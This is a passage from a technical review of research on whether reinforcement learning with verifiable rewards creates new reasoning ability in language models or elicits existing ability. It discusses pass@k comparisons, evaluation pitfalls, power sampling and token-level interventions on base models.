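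Chen and colleagues showed that coverage can be much better than the KL divergence suggests. Suppose the right response to some kind of question is so rare that it never appears in the training data, and the model gives it zero probability. The KL divergence is then infinite, but coverage fails only for that rare response. More generally, the logarithmic loss penalizes very low probabilities on training examples so heavily that the model that minimizes it can't leave many of them uncovered. The resulting bound on coverage doesn't explicitly depend on the length of the response. Like the similar earlier result on behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss, it assumes that some available model matches the data exactly.

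In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence grew in proportion to problem length while coverage stayed about the same. Coverage could also get worse late in training while the KL divergence kept falling, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss is not always the best one to start RL from.

### When checking is easier than generating

If RL mostly makes better use of what the starting model has already learned, it is odd that RL beats further imitation. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies this puzzle in training on human preferences, where people choose the better of two responses. A developer can adjust the model directly to favor the chosen responses, but most leading developers train a reward model on the same choices and then run RL against it. This longer route adds no information about what people want, because the reward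 model is trained only on those choices and the responses sampled during RL come from the model being trained.

Swamy and colleagues proved that both routes lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, mainly that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of preferences. They then compared the routes on summaries of online posts, using the same starting model, human data and training loss. In the longer route, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. The longer route clearly won when GPT-4o judged the results. Nearly tripling its number of prompts barely helped, so its advantage doesn't seem to come from having more training examples.

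They argue that the difference comes from how hard each is to learn from limited data. In a maze, for example, a learner can judge routes using only the rule that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and a few examples can teach this rule. To walk the maze, it must know the right direction at every junction. Learning the rule first and then using RL to find a policy that satisfies it narrows the search to policies that fit some simple rule. The RL step adds computation but no new information.

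A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that reinforcement learning would lose its advantage when checking was no easier than generating. With two-word summaries, which take little planning, the advantage shrank to about one percentage point. They also tried a reward that counts the words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human summary. Scoring perfectly by this measure requires knowing the human summary, so checking is no easier than generating. In that test, reinforcement learning with a learned reward model brought no improvement.

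The two-word test alone is ambiguous, because shorter texts also leave less room for drift. The word-matching test is better on this point, since the summaries kept their normal length. But its reward depends on a human summary that the reward model isn't given, so the reward model may just have been poor. The hypothesis fits all the results, but the experiments couldn't rule out smaller contributions from other causes.

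In RLVR, checking an answer can be much easier than generating one. A program can compare a final answer with the correct one, such as 408, without any training or mathematical skill. The result carries at most one bit of information per response, far less than a written solution would. But the check applies to any solution the model writes, so it can select good reasoning that no demonstration contained.

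### A task of 100 steps, with and without training

Coverage can be very low even when a model is good at every part of a task. If a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds independently with the same probability, and one error ruins the result, the probability of success is the accuracy per step raised to the power of 100.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps, one try | 100 steps, one try | 100 steps, pass@256 | Average samples to first success on 100 steps |
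|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 0.7% | 37,600 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 78% | 169 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | over 99.9% | 2.7 |

A model with 90% accuracy per step will almost always fail such a 100-step task, even with 256 attempts. At 99% accuracy, it succeeds in more than a third of single attempts. Someone who saw only the scores on 100-step tasks would conclude that the model had gained a new ability, but someone who saw only the scores on 10-step tasks would see an ordinary gain in reliability. By this report's definitions, the change is creation at a budget of 256 samples but elicitation at a budget of 100,000, because with that many samples the untrained model would solve the task about 93% of the time.

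RL on the 100-step task alone would progress slowly at first. With 90% accuracy per step, only about one in 590 groups of 64 samples would contain a success. On 10-step tasks, almost every group would contain both successes and failures, and what the model learned about single steps would carry over to the longer task. LeCun's formula for the failure of long answers is the same calculation with the error rate held fixed, but training can lower that rate.

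Wang and colleagues illustrate this argument with a five-step chain. If accuracy per step rises from 30% to 70%, success on the whole chain rises from 0.24% to 16.8%, which they call a new capability. They describe 0.24% as equivalent to no successes in 128 samples, but 128 samples would contain at least one success about 27% of the time. Their example is therefore closer to a rare ability than to a missing one. They also found that models trained only on single operations improved on longer chains.

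The table assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If a model instead chose a sound approach in 90% of attempts, and got every step right in those attempts and every step wrong in the others, its accuracy per step would still be 90%, but it would complete the 100-step task 90% of the time. Raising its accuracy per step to 99% would raise its completion rate only to 99%. Real models are somewhere between these two cases. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier errors made later ones more likely, and some models can notice and repair their errors. Both effects make the power formula unreliable for predicting how much a small gain in accuracy per step would improve task completion.

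The argument also fails if one necessary skill is missing. If 99 steps are perfect and the last succeeds once in a million tries, the whole task also succeeds once in a million tries. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, therefore proposes measuring both how often a starting model produces complete solutions and how well it performs each step on its own. A model can do well on the individual steps but never sample a complete solution, which leaves RL with nothing to reinforce.

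Feedback on every step removes much of this difficulty. With a reward only at the end, the model with 90% accuracy needs about 37,600 full attempts for one success. If a checker approved or rejected each step and the model could retry, it would average 1.1 tries per step, or about 111 in total. Foster and colleagues proved a result of this kind. It requires coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses, provided that the best policy can be written as a token-by-token model of the required form. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu showed that with such feedback the number of rewards needed grows only linearly with length. In their simulation, the success rate on questions with almost no initial chance of success rose with step-by-step rewards but stayed at zero with a reward only at the end.

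Their checker has access to the one correct response, so every prefix it approves leads to the right answer. Such a checker is rarely available for mathematical proofs or computer programs. A line of a proof can be valid and still not help prove the result, and finding that out may be as hard as finishing the proof.

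## Comparing base and trained models by repeated sampling

In theory, what RL can add depends on how often the starting model already succeeds. Researchers can test this by sampling many responses to the same problems from the model before and after RL and comparing pass@k as k grows.

### Estimating pass@k

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k needs the true success rate p, which nobody knows. Drawing exactly k responses and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives one that is too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed. The standard method draws n responses, where n is at least k, counts the c correct ones, and calculates

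$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of the possible groups of k responses from the n that contain no correct one. Each group is a fair sample of k independent responses, so averaging over all the groups gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k. With one correct response out of four, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. Plugging p = 25% into 1 − (1 − p)^k would give about 44%.

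When k equals n, the estimate for a problem is 1 if the model ever succeeded and 0 if it never did. At the right-hand end of a pass@k curve, one lucky response therefore counts as much as 200 correct ones.

An RL-trained model can do better than its base model at k = 1 but worse at k = 256. This would happen on a benchmark of two problems if RL raised the success rate on problem A from 20% to 90% and lowered it on problem B from 2% to 0.05%.

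| Samples k | Base, A | Base, B | Base average | Trained, A | Trained, B | Trained average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 11% | 90% | 0.05% | 45% |
| 8 | 83% | 15% | 49% | over 99.9% | 0.4% | 50% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.7% | over 99.9% | 12% | 56% |

The trained model is four times as good on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at nine attempts, entirely because of problem B. Yet with 10,000 samples, the trained model would also solve B more than 99% of the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, therefore recommends reporting pass@1 for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about capability.

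### The crossing curves

In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues made this comparison across mathematics, programming and questions about images in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion with versions that another team had trained with GRPO. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American high-school competition. They drew 1,024 responses per problem on the AIME and 128 on most other benchmarks. They also tested Oat-Zero and DAPO, two RL-trained models with high AIME scores.

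The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but still fell behind as k increased. The curves for code and images were similar.

The sets of solved problems show a similar pattern. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those and no others. On about 50 programming problems, another trained model failed on four that its starting model could solve and solved one that its starting model could not.

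Yue and colleagues then ran GRPO themselves on 2,000 competition problems, keeping 821 others for testing.

| Model | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

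Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the test problems rose by about 3 points while pass@256 fell by more than 4, so the model became more reliable but solved a narrower range of problems. Even in these experiments, though, trained models sometimes beat the base model at large k. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, all six trained models did so at k = 256 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, but by only one to six problems.

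Were the trained model's solutions already typical of the base model? Yue and colleagues measured this with *perplexity*:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Perplexity is low when a model assigns high probability to the tokens of a text. For two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues took 16 responses from each model and calculated their perplexity under the base model. The trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, so Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model was likely to write such solutions by itself.

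That conclusion is too strong. It rests on only two problems, and perplexity averages over tokens, so it can hide a single decisive step. If the base model gives one crucial token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a million, the perplexity is only 1.4% higher than if that token were certain, yet the base model would almost never write the solution. Experiments test this possibility more directly when they change a few tokens of a base model's output and then measure pass@256.

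DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, distilled from solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, stayed clearly above its base model at every k. Oat-Zero, trained from the same base model with RL, did not. This difference fits Li and Liu's warning against equating SFT with elicitation and RL with creation.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.999^1,024) of solving a problem within 1,024 tries. On 30 problems, it would solve about 19, as many as the trained model in Yue's list and four fewer than the base model.

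Language models guess some answers more often than others. Rough reasoning might narrow an answer to 20 plausible values, and a hundred guesses among those would almost certainly include the right one. But a model that keeps repeating one wrong answer gains nothing from more attempts. Since RL usually makes answers less varied, guessing is likely to help the base model more. The base model can therefore overtake the trained one as the number of attempts grows, even if the two reason equally well.

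Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses explained the crossings. They removed AIME problems that a model could occasionally answer without writing any reasoning, which left 18, and the curves still crossed. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest of these problems. Of the six problems they could judge, the base model had at least one sound solution for five and the trained model for four. A guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests, so the crossings on coding problems are harder to dismiss as luck.

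But reading solutions by hand can miss errors. One response that they print as an example of correct reasoning by the base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then writes 805 where it should have 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is correct.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, addressed this objection with a measure called CoT-Pass@K. It uses the same estimator but counts a response as correct only if its answer is correct and its reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT) is sound. Another language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, checked each response several times. They reported scores under three rules, which required approval from at least one check, a majority of checks, or every check.

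On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version, DAPO, by ordinary pass@k, but DAPO stayed clearly ahead by CoT-Pass@K at every k up to 1,024. This gap was wider on the 2025 problems, which the base model couldn't have memorized because they came out after its training data ended.

A reward for answers alone can improve reasoning if sound reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to lead to a right answer. Sound reasoning then earns above-average rewards within its group, so GRPO reinforces it on average. This argument applies to the training questions and is little help in predicting which new problems a model will be able to solve. Lucky guesses also earn rewards, and Wen and colleagues found that many responses to easy training questions still had flawed reasoning after most of their final answers had become correct.

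The CoT-Pass@K result is good evidence that guessing inflates base-model scores on the AIME, but weaker evidence that RL adds new ability. DAPO had a much less clear advantage on MATH500 and AMC 2023, an easier competition, and showed no improvement on Minerva. The judge can also make mistakes and may favor the orderly style that RL tends to produce.

Code can be checked without a judge. In a later version of the paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with the distilled model its RL training started from. On most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the trained model kept its lead up to k = 1,024. A second RL-trained model, Skywork-OR1, also stayed ahead on the one version they tested it on, where the difference at large k came only from medium and hard problems. These results conflict with the crossings Yue found in code. Neither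 pattern seems to hold for all training recipes.

### Longer training and larger models

In the 2025 paper ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, Mingjie Liu and others disputed the claim that RL only makes answers the base model can already produce more likely. They argued that earlier runs had been too short and covered too narrow a range of tasks. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer on more varied problems, and reported that it solved some tasks its base model never did, however many times they sampled the base model. They also acknowledged that pass@k had fallen on other tasks.

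Graph coloring, in which the model must color the points of a graph so that no two connected points match, shows both elicitation and something closer to creation. In tables from Wu and colleagues, ProRL scored 100% on graphs with 15 points with one sample, while the base model scored 10%. The base model reached 100% within 512 samples, so the gain is elicitation. On graphs with 20 points, the base model scored zero with either one or two samples, while ProRL scored 88% with one and 98% with two. Wu and colleagues classify this task as an expansion of what the model can solve. Since the larger puzzle is a longer version of the smaller one, the gain may come only from greater accuracy per step.

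In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether scale affects the outcome by applying RL directly to a base model with a trillion parameters. Early in training, pass@1024 rose and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They call the first phase discovery and the second sharpening, and suggest that the two camps had each described part of the same process. After 3,600 steps, the model solved 89% of AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt, compared with 72% for a 104-billion-parameter model after 5,200 steps.

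The rise in pass@1024 counts as creation at a budget of 1,024 samples. Some of the rise may come from using the required format and stopping properly, which were also rewarded in training. A base model that fails to do these things can lose credit for problems it could otherwise solve. Tang and colleagues describe the knowledge from pretraining as a "rigid upper bound" and say that RL can't invent mathematical concepts that the training data lacked.

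RL's starting point may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL after SFT raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32, whereas RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), the project that trained several of the models Yue tested, concluded that RL improves base models and does more than rerank their existing outputs. But Yue's mathematics models had also gone straight from pretraining to RL, and their pass@k curves still crossed those of the base models. A gain at k = 32 doesn't contradict that result, because many of the curves crossed at larger k.

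Yue and colleagues suggested that RL might find new behavior if models could interact with an environment over several turns. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) offers some support from agents that look up information with tools. On one category of tasks, the base model did slightly better at k = 1 (36.3% against 33.5%). The RL-trained agent overtook it near k = 4 and led by about 4 points at k = 64, whereas in Yue's results the base model overtook the RL-trained one. This is weak evidence because the gap is small and comes from a single category.

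### Noise, token limits and weak baselines

A crossing means that the trained model is better at some small k and worse at some larger one. Separate error bars at each k can't establish both, because estimates at neighboring values reuse the same responses. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) instead calculates a 95% confidence band for the whole curve of differences between the models. It counts a crossing only if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger one.

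Yang applied this test to nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. For all four, the base and trained models' curves appeared to cross at between 25 and 74 samples, but only one crossing passed the test, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for the number of comparisons. The other crossings may still be real, because with 1,000 problems and 256 samples each, the test had only a 14% chance of confirming a crossing of the size estimated for ProRL.

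The limit on response length can also create or hide a crossing. A response that runs out of tokens before it gives an answer counts as wrong, and base models often ramble. ProRL and DeepScaleR, another RL-trained model, share a base model. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, that base model ran out on 30.6% of its responses, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR and 2.0% for ProRL. DeepScaleR's curve didn't cross its base model's at that limit. At 16,000 tokens the curves appeared to cross, but the crossing didn't pass the test until the limit was 32,000.

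Part of ProRL's apparent advantage therefore came from an unfairly low score for its base model. Raising the token limit from 8,000 to 16,000 cut Yang's estimate of the advantage from 3.27 to 2.56 in log-odds. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu report a similar problem in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. Most of the seven widely shared RL papers they examined gave base-model scores well below official or standardized ones. In several cases, the trained model was worse than a properly tested base model. They add that better prompts, answer extraction and sampling settings could match the reported gains without training.

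For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training set, and allowed about 32,000 tokens per response. Gaps in the table are in percentage points, and a positive number means the trained model scored higher.

| Trained model | Gap at k = 1 | Gap at k = 128 | Crossing confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes, between k = 11 and 61 |
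| ProRL, 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes, between k = 12 and 63 |
| AceReason, 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

So crossings do occur, but the confirmed losses are small and don't appear in every model. The larger models also had different training, so the comparison doesn't show that size prevents them.

### Lost problems and lost diversity

A pass@k curve shows only the net effect of gains and losses. ProRL failed in all 128 attempts on 33 problems that its base model had solved at least once, and Yang's figures imply that it solved 11 that the base model never solved. Both ProRL's supporters and its critics could fairly cite these results. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) follows Wu and colleagues in reporting these two groups separately, along with the problems that both models solve and those that neither solves.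 This is more informative than a single curve, but it still describes only a model's accessible support at the budget tested.

Yang found a much less regular pattern than sharpening might suggest, which is that RL helps with easy problems and harms hard ones across the board. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On average, success rates on hard problems rose. Without the 33 lost problems, ProRL would have scored about one point above its base model at k = 128 instead of two below.

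On the lost problems, the trained models nearly always finished their responses and gave a properly formatted answer. More than half the time they gave the same wrong answer, compared with about a third of the time on other problems of similar difficulty. Bad luck in sampling doesn't explain all of these losses. In an earlier test of ProRL at 16,000 tokens, 13 of 22 lost problems remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts each. For nine such problems, Yang also gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution written by the base model. Even when this beginning was 4,096 tokens long, ProRL reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

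Yang's controlled runs link these losses to the training method. Four versions of GRPO, all starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model, gained about 23 points at k = 1 in the best-documented run, but all fell behind the base model at around 200 samples. At k = 4,096 they trailed it by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000. SFT on reference solutions gained only 12 points at k = 1 but was still 24 problems ahead of the base model at k = 4,096. The GRPO deficits at k = 4,096 were within the margin of error, and the runs lasted only 100 updates, so the evidence is stronger for the contrast with SFT than for the size of the loss.

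GRPO also reduced the average number of different final answers per problem from 18 to about 4, while SFT left between 8 and 9. Most of this large loss of diversity is harmless or even useful, because when a problem has one right answer, all the others are wrong. The loss does harm when the correct answer disappears. Pass@k gives full credit for any correct response, so it can't detect when a model that once used several valid methods now always uses the same one.

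The trained model's less random sampling only partly explains the crossings. Yue and colleagues raised its sampling temperature, which makes output more varied, until its output was as unpredictable as the base model's. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. The extra randomness spread probability over many tokens without bringing back the particular solutions that training had made rare.

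Changes during training seem to work better. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* builds pass@k into the training objective and reports that variety and accuracy can improve together. *Beyond Pass@1* uses the model's own correct solutions to write new versions of the training problems with the same answers, which keeps its output varied. This raised pass@32 by 18.3 points on AIME 2024 and 22.8 points on AIME 2025 compared with standard RLVR. Much of the narrowing therefore depends on how the model is trained. However, these gains are relative to other RL-trained models, so they don't show how many of the additional problems the base model could already solve.

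## Changing a few tokens of a base model's output

Repeated sampling shows which problems a base model can solve given many attempts, but not why it fails to solve them on the first. To find out why, several studies keep the base model's weights fixed, change how some of its tokens are chosen, and measure how much of RL's gain in pass@1 this recovers. If a small change that needs no reward recovers the gain, RL probably elicited an ability the model already had.

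### Sampling from a sharper distribution

If RL only moves probability toward responses that the base model already favors, a different way of sampling should have the same effect without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by raising the probability of each whole response to a power α and rescaling:

$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

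With α = 4, the paper's usual setting, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. RL with a KL penalty would produce the same *power distribution* if β were 1/3 and the reward for a response were the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Power sampling therefore tests whether the base model's own probabilities can replace the checker.

Lowering the temperature also favors likely text, but it works on one token at a time. Suppose a solution can open in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 40% and only one continuation. Opening B has a probability of 60% and three equally likely continuations, so each complete response that starts with B has a probability of 20%. Sampling at a temperature of 1/4 raises the probabilities of the openings to the fourth power, so A comes up only 16% of the time. The power distribution instead raises the probabilities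 of complete responses to the fourth power, so A comes up 84% of the time.

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible responses, so Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two of them. The model writes 192 tokens, and the program then picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. The new version replaces the old one with probability

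$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(\text{new})^\alpha \, q(\text{old} \mid \text{new})}{p(\text{old})^\alpha \, q(\text{new} \mid \text{old})}\right)$$

where q is the probability that the rewriting step turns one version into the other. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next 192 tokens. On MATH500, this took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, trace much of the cost to rewriting from random positions, since at most positions the model has no real choice to make. *Power-SMC* (2026) introduces another sampler for the same distribution that is 7 to 40 times faster and about as accurate.

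The table shows Karan and Du's results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, HumanEval (164 short programming problems) and GPQA (multiple-choice science questions). The GRPO model had trained only on mathematics.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
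| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling recovered 87% of GRPO's gain on MATH500 and beat GRPO on programming. It also kept the responses varied, so its pass@k stayed above GRPO's for every k above 1. But low temperature alone recovered 67% of the gain on MATH500, and power sampling recovered 61% of what remained. The largest win over GRPO, on HumanEval with the small model Phi-3.5-mini, is weak evidence about RL in general, because that GRPO run had barely improved the model even at mathematics.

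Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated the test with stronger RL runs and a base model sampled at a temperature of 0.6. On MATH500, power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of RL's gain for three pairs of models. On the AIME, it did not consistently improve scores. Qwen3-4B scored 10.0% on the 2022–2024 problems with or without power sampling, and 11.1% with *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely token. On the 2025 problems, it scored 13.8% with power sampling and 13.3% with greedy decoding.

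Sharpening helps only when the most likely responses tend to be correct, and a model that solves one AIME problem in ten is usually wrong. Language models can also assign high probability to repetitive text. With power sampling, the share of AIME responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

### Two opening tokens

A change that takes much less compute works better on some models. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed only the first two tokens of each response and let the base model write the rest. They worked mainly with Olmo-3-7B because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released the training data.

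Wang and colleagues' prompt ended without a period, and the model often supplied one. Half of its correct responses to MATH500 problems began with a period and a blank line, compared with 14% of its incorrect ones. To find the best opening, they listed the 20 most likely two-token openings. With each opening, they sampled 16 responses to each of 30 training problems, then kept the opening whose responses most often agreed on the final answer. This search used no answer key and no RL-trained model.

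For Olmo-3-7B, the search selected a period and blank line (a single token) followed by "Okay". This opening raised the model's pass@1 on MATH500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with RL. For Qwen3-14B, the search selected "Alright" and a comma, which raised the score from 72% to 87%, the same as after RL. Some other openings doubled the response length but scored below the unaided model, so longer responses don't explain the gain. Ten openings made of randomly chosen tokens scored between 27% and 47%.

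Without a fixed opening, Olmo-3-7B solved 94% of MATH500 problems at least once in 16 attempts. Single attempts often failed because their opening led the model to guess without showing any work. On one word problem, a response that opened with "Answer" was five tokens long and wrong, while one that opened with "Okay" worked through the problem in 335 tokens and got it right.

RL makes the useful openings more common. Over 300 steps of GRPO, the probability of the selected opening rose from 14% to 65% in Olmo-3-7B and from 4% to 58% in Qwen3-14B. Given the same preceding text, the base and trained models' predictions differed most at the first two tokens. Wang and colleagues then had one model start each response and the other finish it, switching two tokens after the first blank line.

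| Model that opens | Model that continues | MATH500, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7% |
| Base | RL | 43.7% |
| RL | RL | 75.1% |
| RL | Base | 77.7% |

When the RL model continued a response that the base model had begun, it did hardly better than the base model. So for Olmo-3-7B on this benchmark, nearly all of RL's gain depends on how the response begins.

"Okay" has this effect because it opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's mid-training data, a selected collection used late in pretraining. These examples work through problems at length, with pauses and checks. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the collection and repeating the mid-training.

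After training on the original text, the model scored 2.4% on MATH500 when its responses had to start with "Chicken". When prompted to factor an expression, it wrote a problem about chicken nuggets instead. After training on the edited text, it scored 37.2% with "Chicken" and 38.3% with "Okay". Applying the edit to the full 100 billion tokens raised the "Chicken" score to 76.9%.

"Okay" kept working after the edit, probably because the model had learned the association before mid-training. A second edit removed the effect by putting "Okay" in place of the label "Question:" in short question-and-answer documents. The score with "Okay" then fell to 0.2%, and in a printed example the model wrote a new question instead of solving the one it had. These edits are strong evidence that the opening works by selecting which kind of training document the model imitates. (In a smaller case study, openings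 also changed how often the model refused harmful requests.)

The method depends on the model having suitable documents to imitate. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B. The best openings added only 2 to 3 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already writes out its solutions without them.

### Borrowing tokens from the RL model

Zhang and colleagues studied changes beyond the opening of the response, using harder problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated new responses by running the base and RL models on the same text at each step. When the models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the RL model's. Otherwise they sampled from the base model.

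The program took about 4% of tokens from the RL model, and pass@1 rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of RL's gain. Responses nearly doubled in length, to about the RL model's average. On MATH500, the same rule recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models. An earlier study, *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), swapped tokens in both directions. A small share of RL tokens reproduced the gain in the base model's text, and a similarly small share of base tokens erased it in the RL model's text.

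One AIME problem asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation. The base model could find the two families of solutions, but it never gave the right answer in 16 attempts. In one response that used some of the RL model's tokens, it counted 51 pairs in one family and 67 in the other, for a total of 118. The base model's most likely next token would have started a new section, but the RL model's was "Wait". With "Wait" in its place, the response went on to check whether the families overlapped, and the base model wrote most of that check. The families shared the pair (0, 0), so the answer was 117.

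Every response that used tokens from the RL model began with "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with that word, with no other replacements, raised pass@1 to 13.2%, or 35% of RL's gain. The later replacements added another 5.2 points, bringing it to 18.4%. Some of those points could come from avoiding random sampling where the base model is unsure, so Zhang and colleagues kept the opening and used the base model's most likely token wherever the two models disagreed. This reached 14.7%, so the remaining 3.7 points depended on the RL model's choices.

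Simple rules did not reproduce those choices. When the base model was forced to write "Wait" each time it started a new section after a formula, its pass@1 fell to 4.5%, although the RL model used the word nearly six times per response. Pauses and openings made up about 2% of the replacements in the successful responses that Zhang and colleagues examined. Three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording, and nobody has worked out how many of those mattered.

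Borrowing tokens also avoided the loss at large k that Yue and colleagues had found in RL-trained models. The last row of the table is a control in which the RL model generated a random 92% of the responses in full and the base model generated the rest.

| Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| RL model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
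| Borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of whole responses | 19.0% | 38.8% | 61.5% |

At 256 attempts, borrowing tokens beat the RL model by 6.1 points, or about seven problems, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 11.0. Its lead over the base model was nearly as large, but the interval for that lead just includes zero. The pattern was the same with Qwen3-8B. So the RL model's better choices can be separated, at least partly, from its loss of variety. The method takes extra compute because it runs two models at every step. Zhang and colleagues also graded only final answers, so lucky guesses may account for part of the lead.

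### Why the opening's share differs

Both October 2026 papers tested a fixed opening, which recovered all of RL's gain in Wang and colleagues' headline result but only 35% in Zhang's. Much of the difference comes from the benchmarks. On AIME 2024, Wang and colleagues' opening raised Olmo-3-7B from 12.0% to 23.3%, while the RL model scored 35.2%. The opening therefore recovered 49% of the gain on that benchmark, which is much closer to Zhang's result.

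The two studies also had different baseline scores. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 44% or 55% on MATH500 in Wang and colleagues' tests, depending on the prompt, but 71% in Zhang and colleagues' setup, which used a chat format. In Wang's tests, the model reached about 71% only with the best opening. Zhang's prompt had probably already produced part of the gain that the opening gave in Wang's tests.

The strength of the RL training also matters, because a weak run produces a smaller gain to recover. Qwen3-14B with a fixed opening scored 30.0% on AIME 2024, while its RL-trained version scored 26.6%. But that version was trained on the easier MATH problems, with about a third as many sampled responses as Zhang's 4-billion-parameter model.

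Token limits may explain some of the remaining difference. Wang and colleagues allowed nearly 32,000 tokens per response, while Zhang and colleagues allowed about 8,000, a limit that could cut off the long deliberation a good opening triggers. However, when Wang and colleagues cut their MATH500 responses short, the opening helped at every limit from 1,000 tokens up, so a tight limit doesn't remove the effect on easier problems. They didn't report the same test on the AIME. Zhang and colleagues also copied their opening from the RL model instead of searching for the best one, so 35% may understate how much an opening can help.

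### Who chooses the tokens

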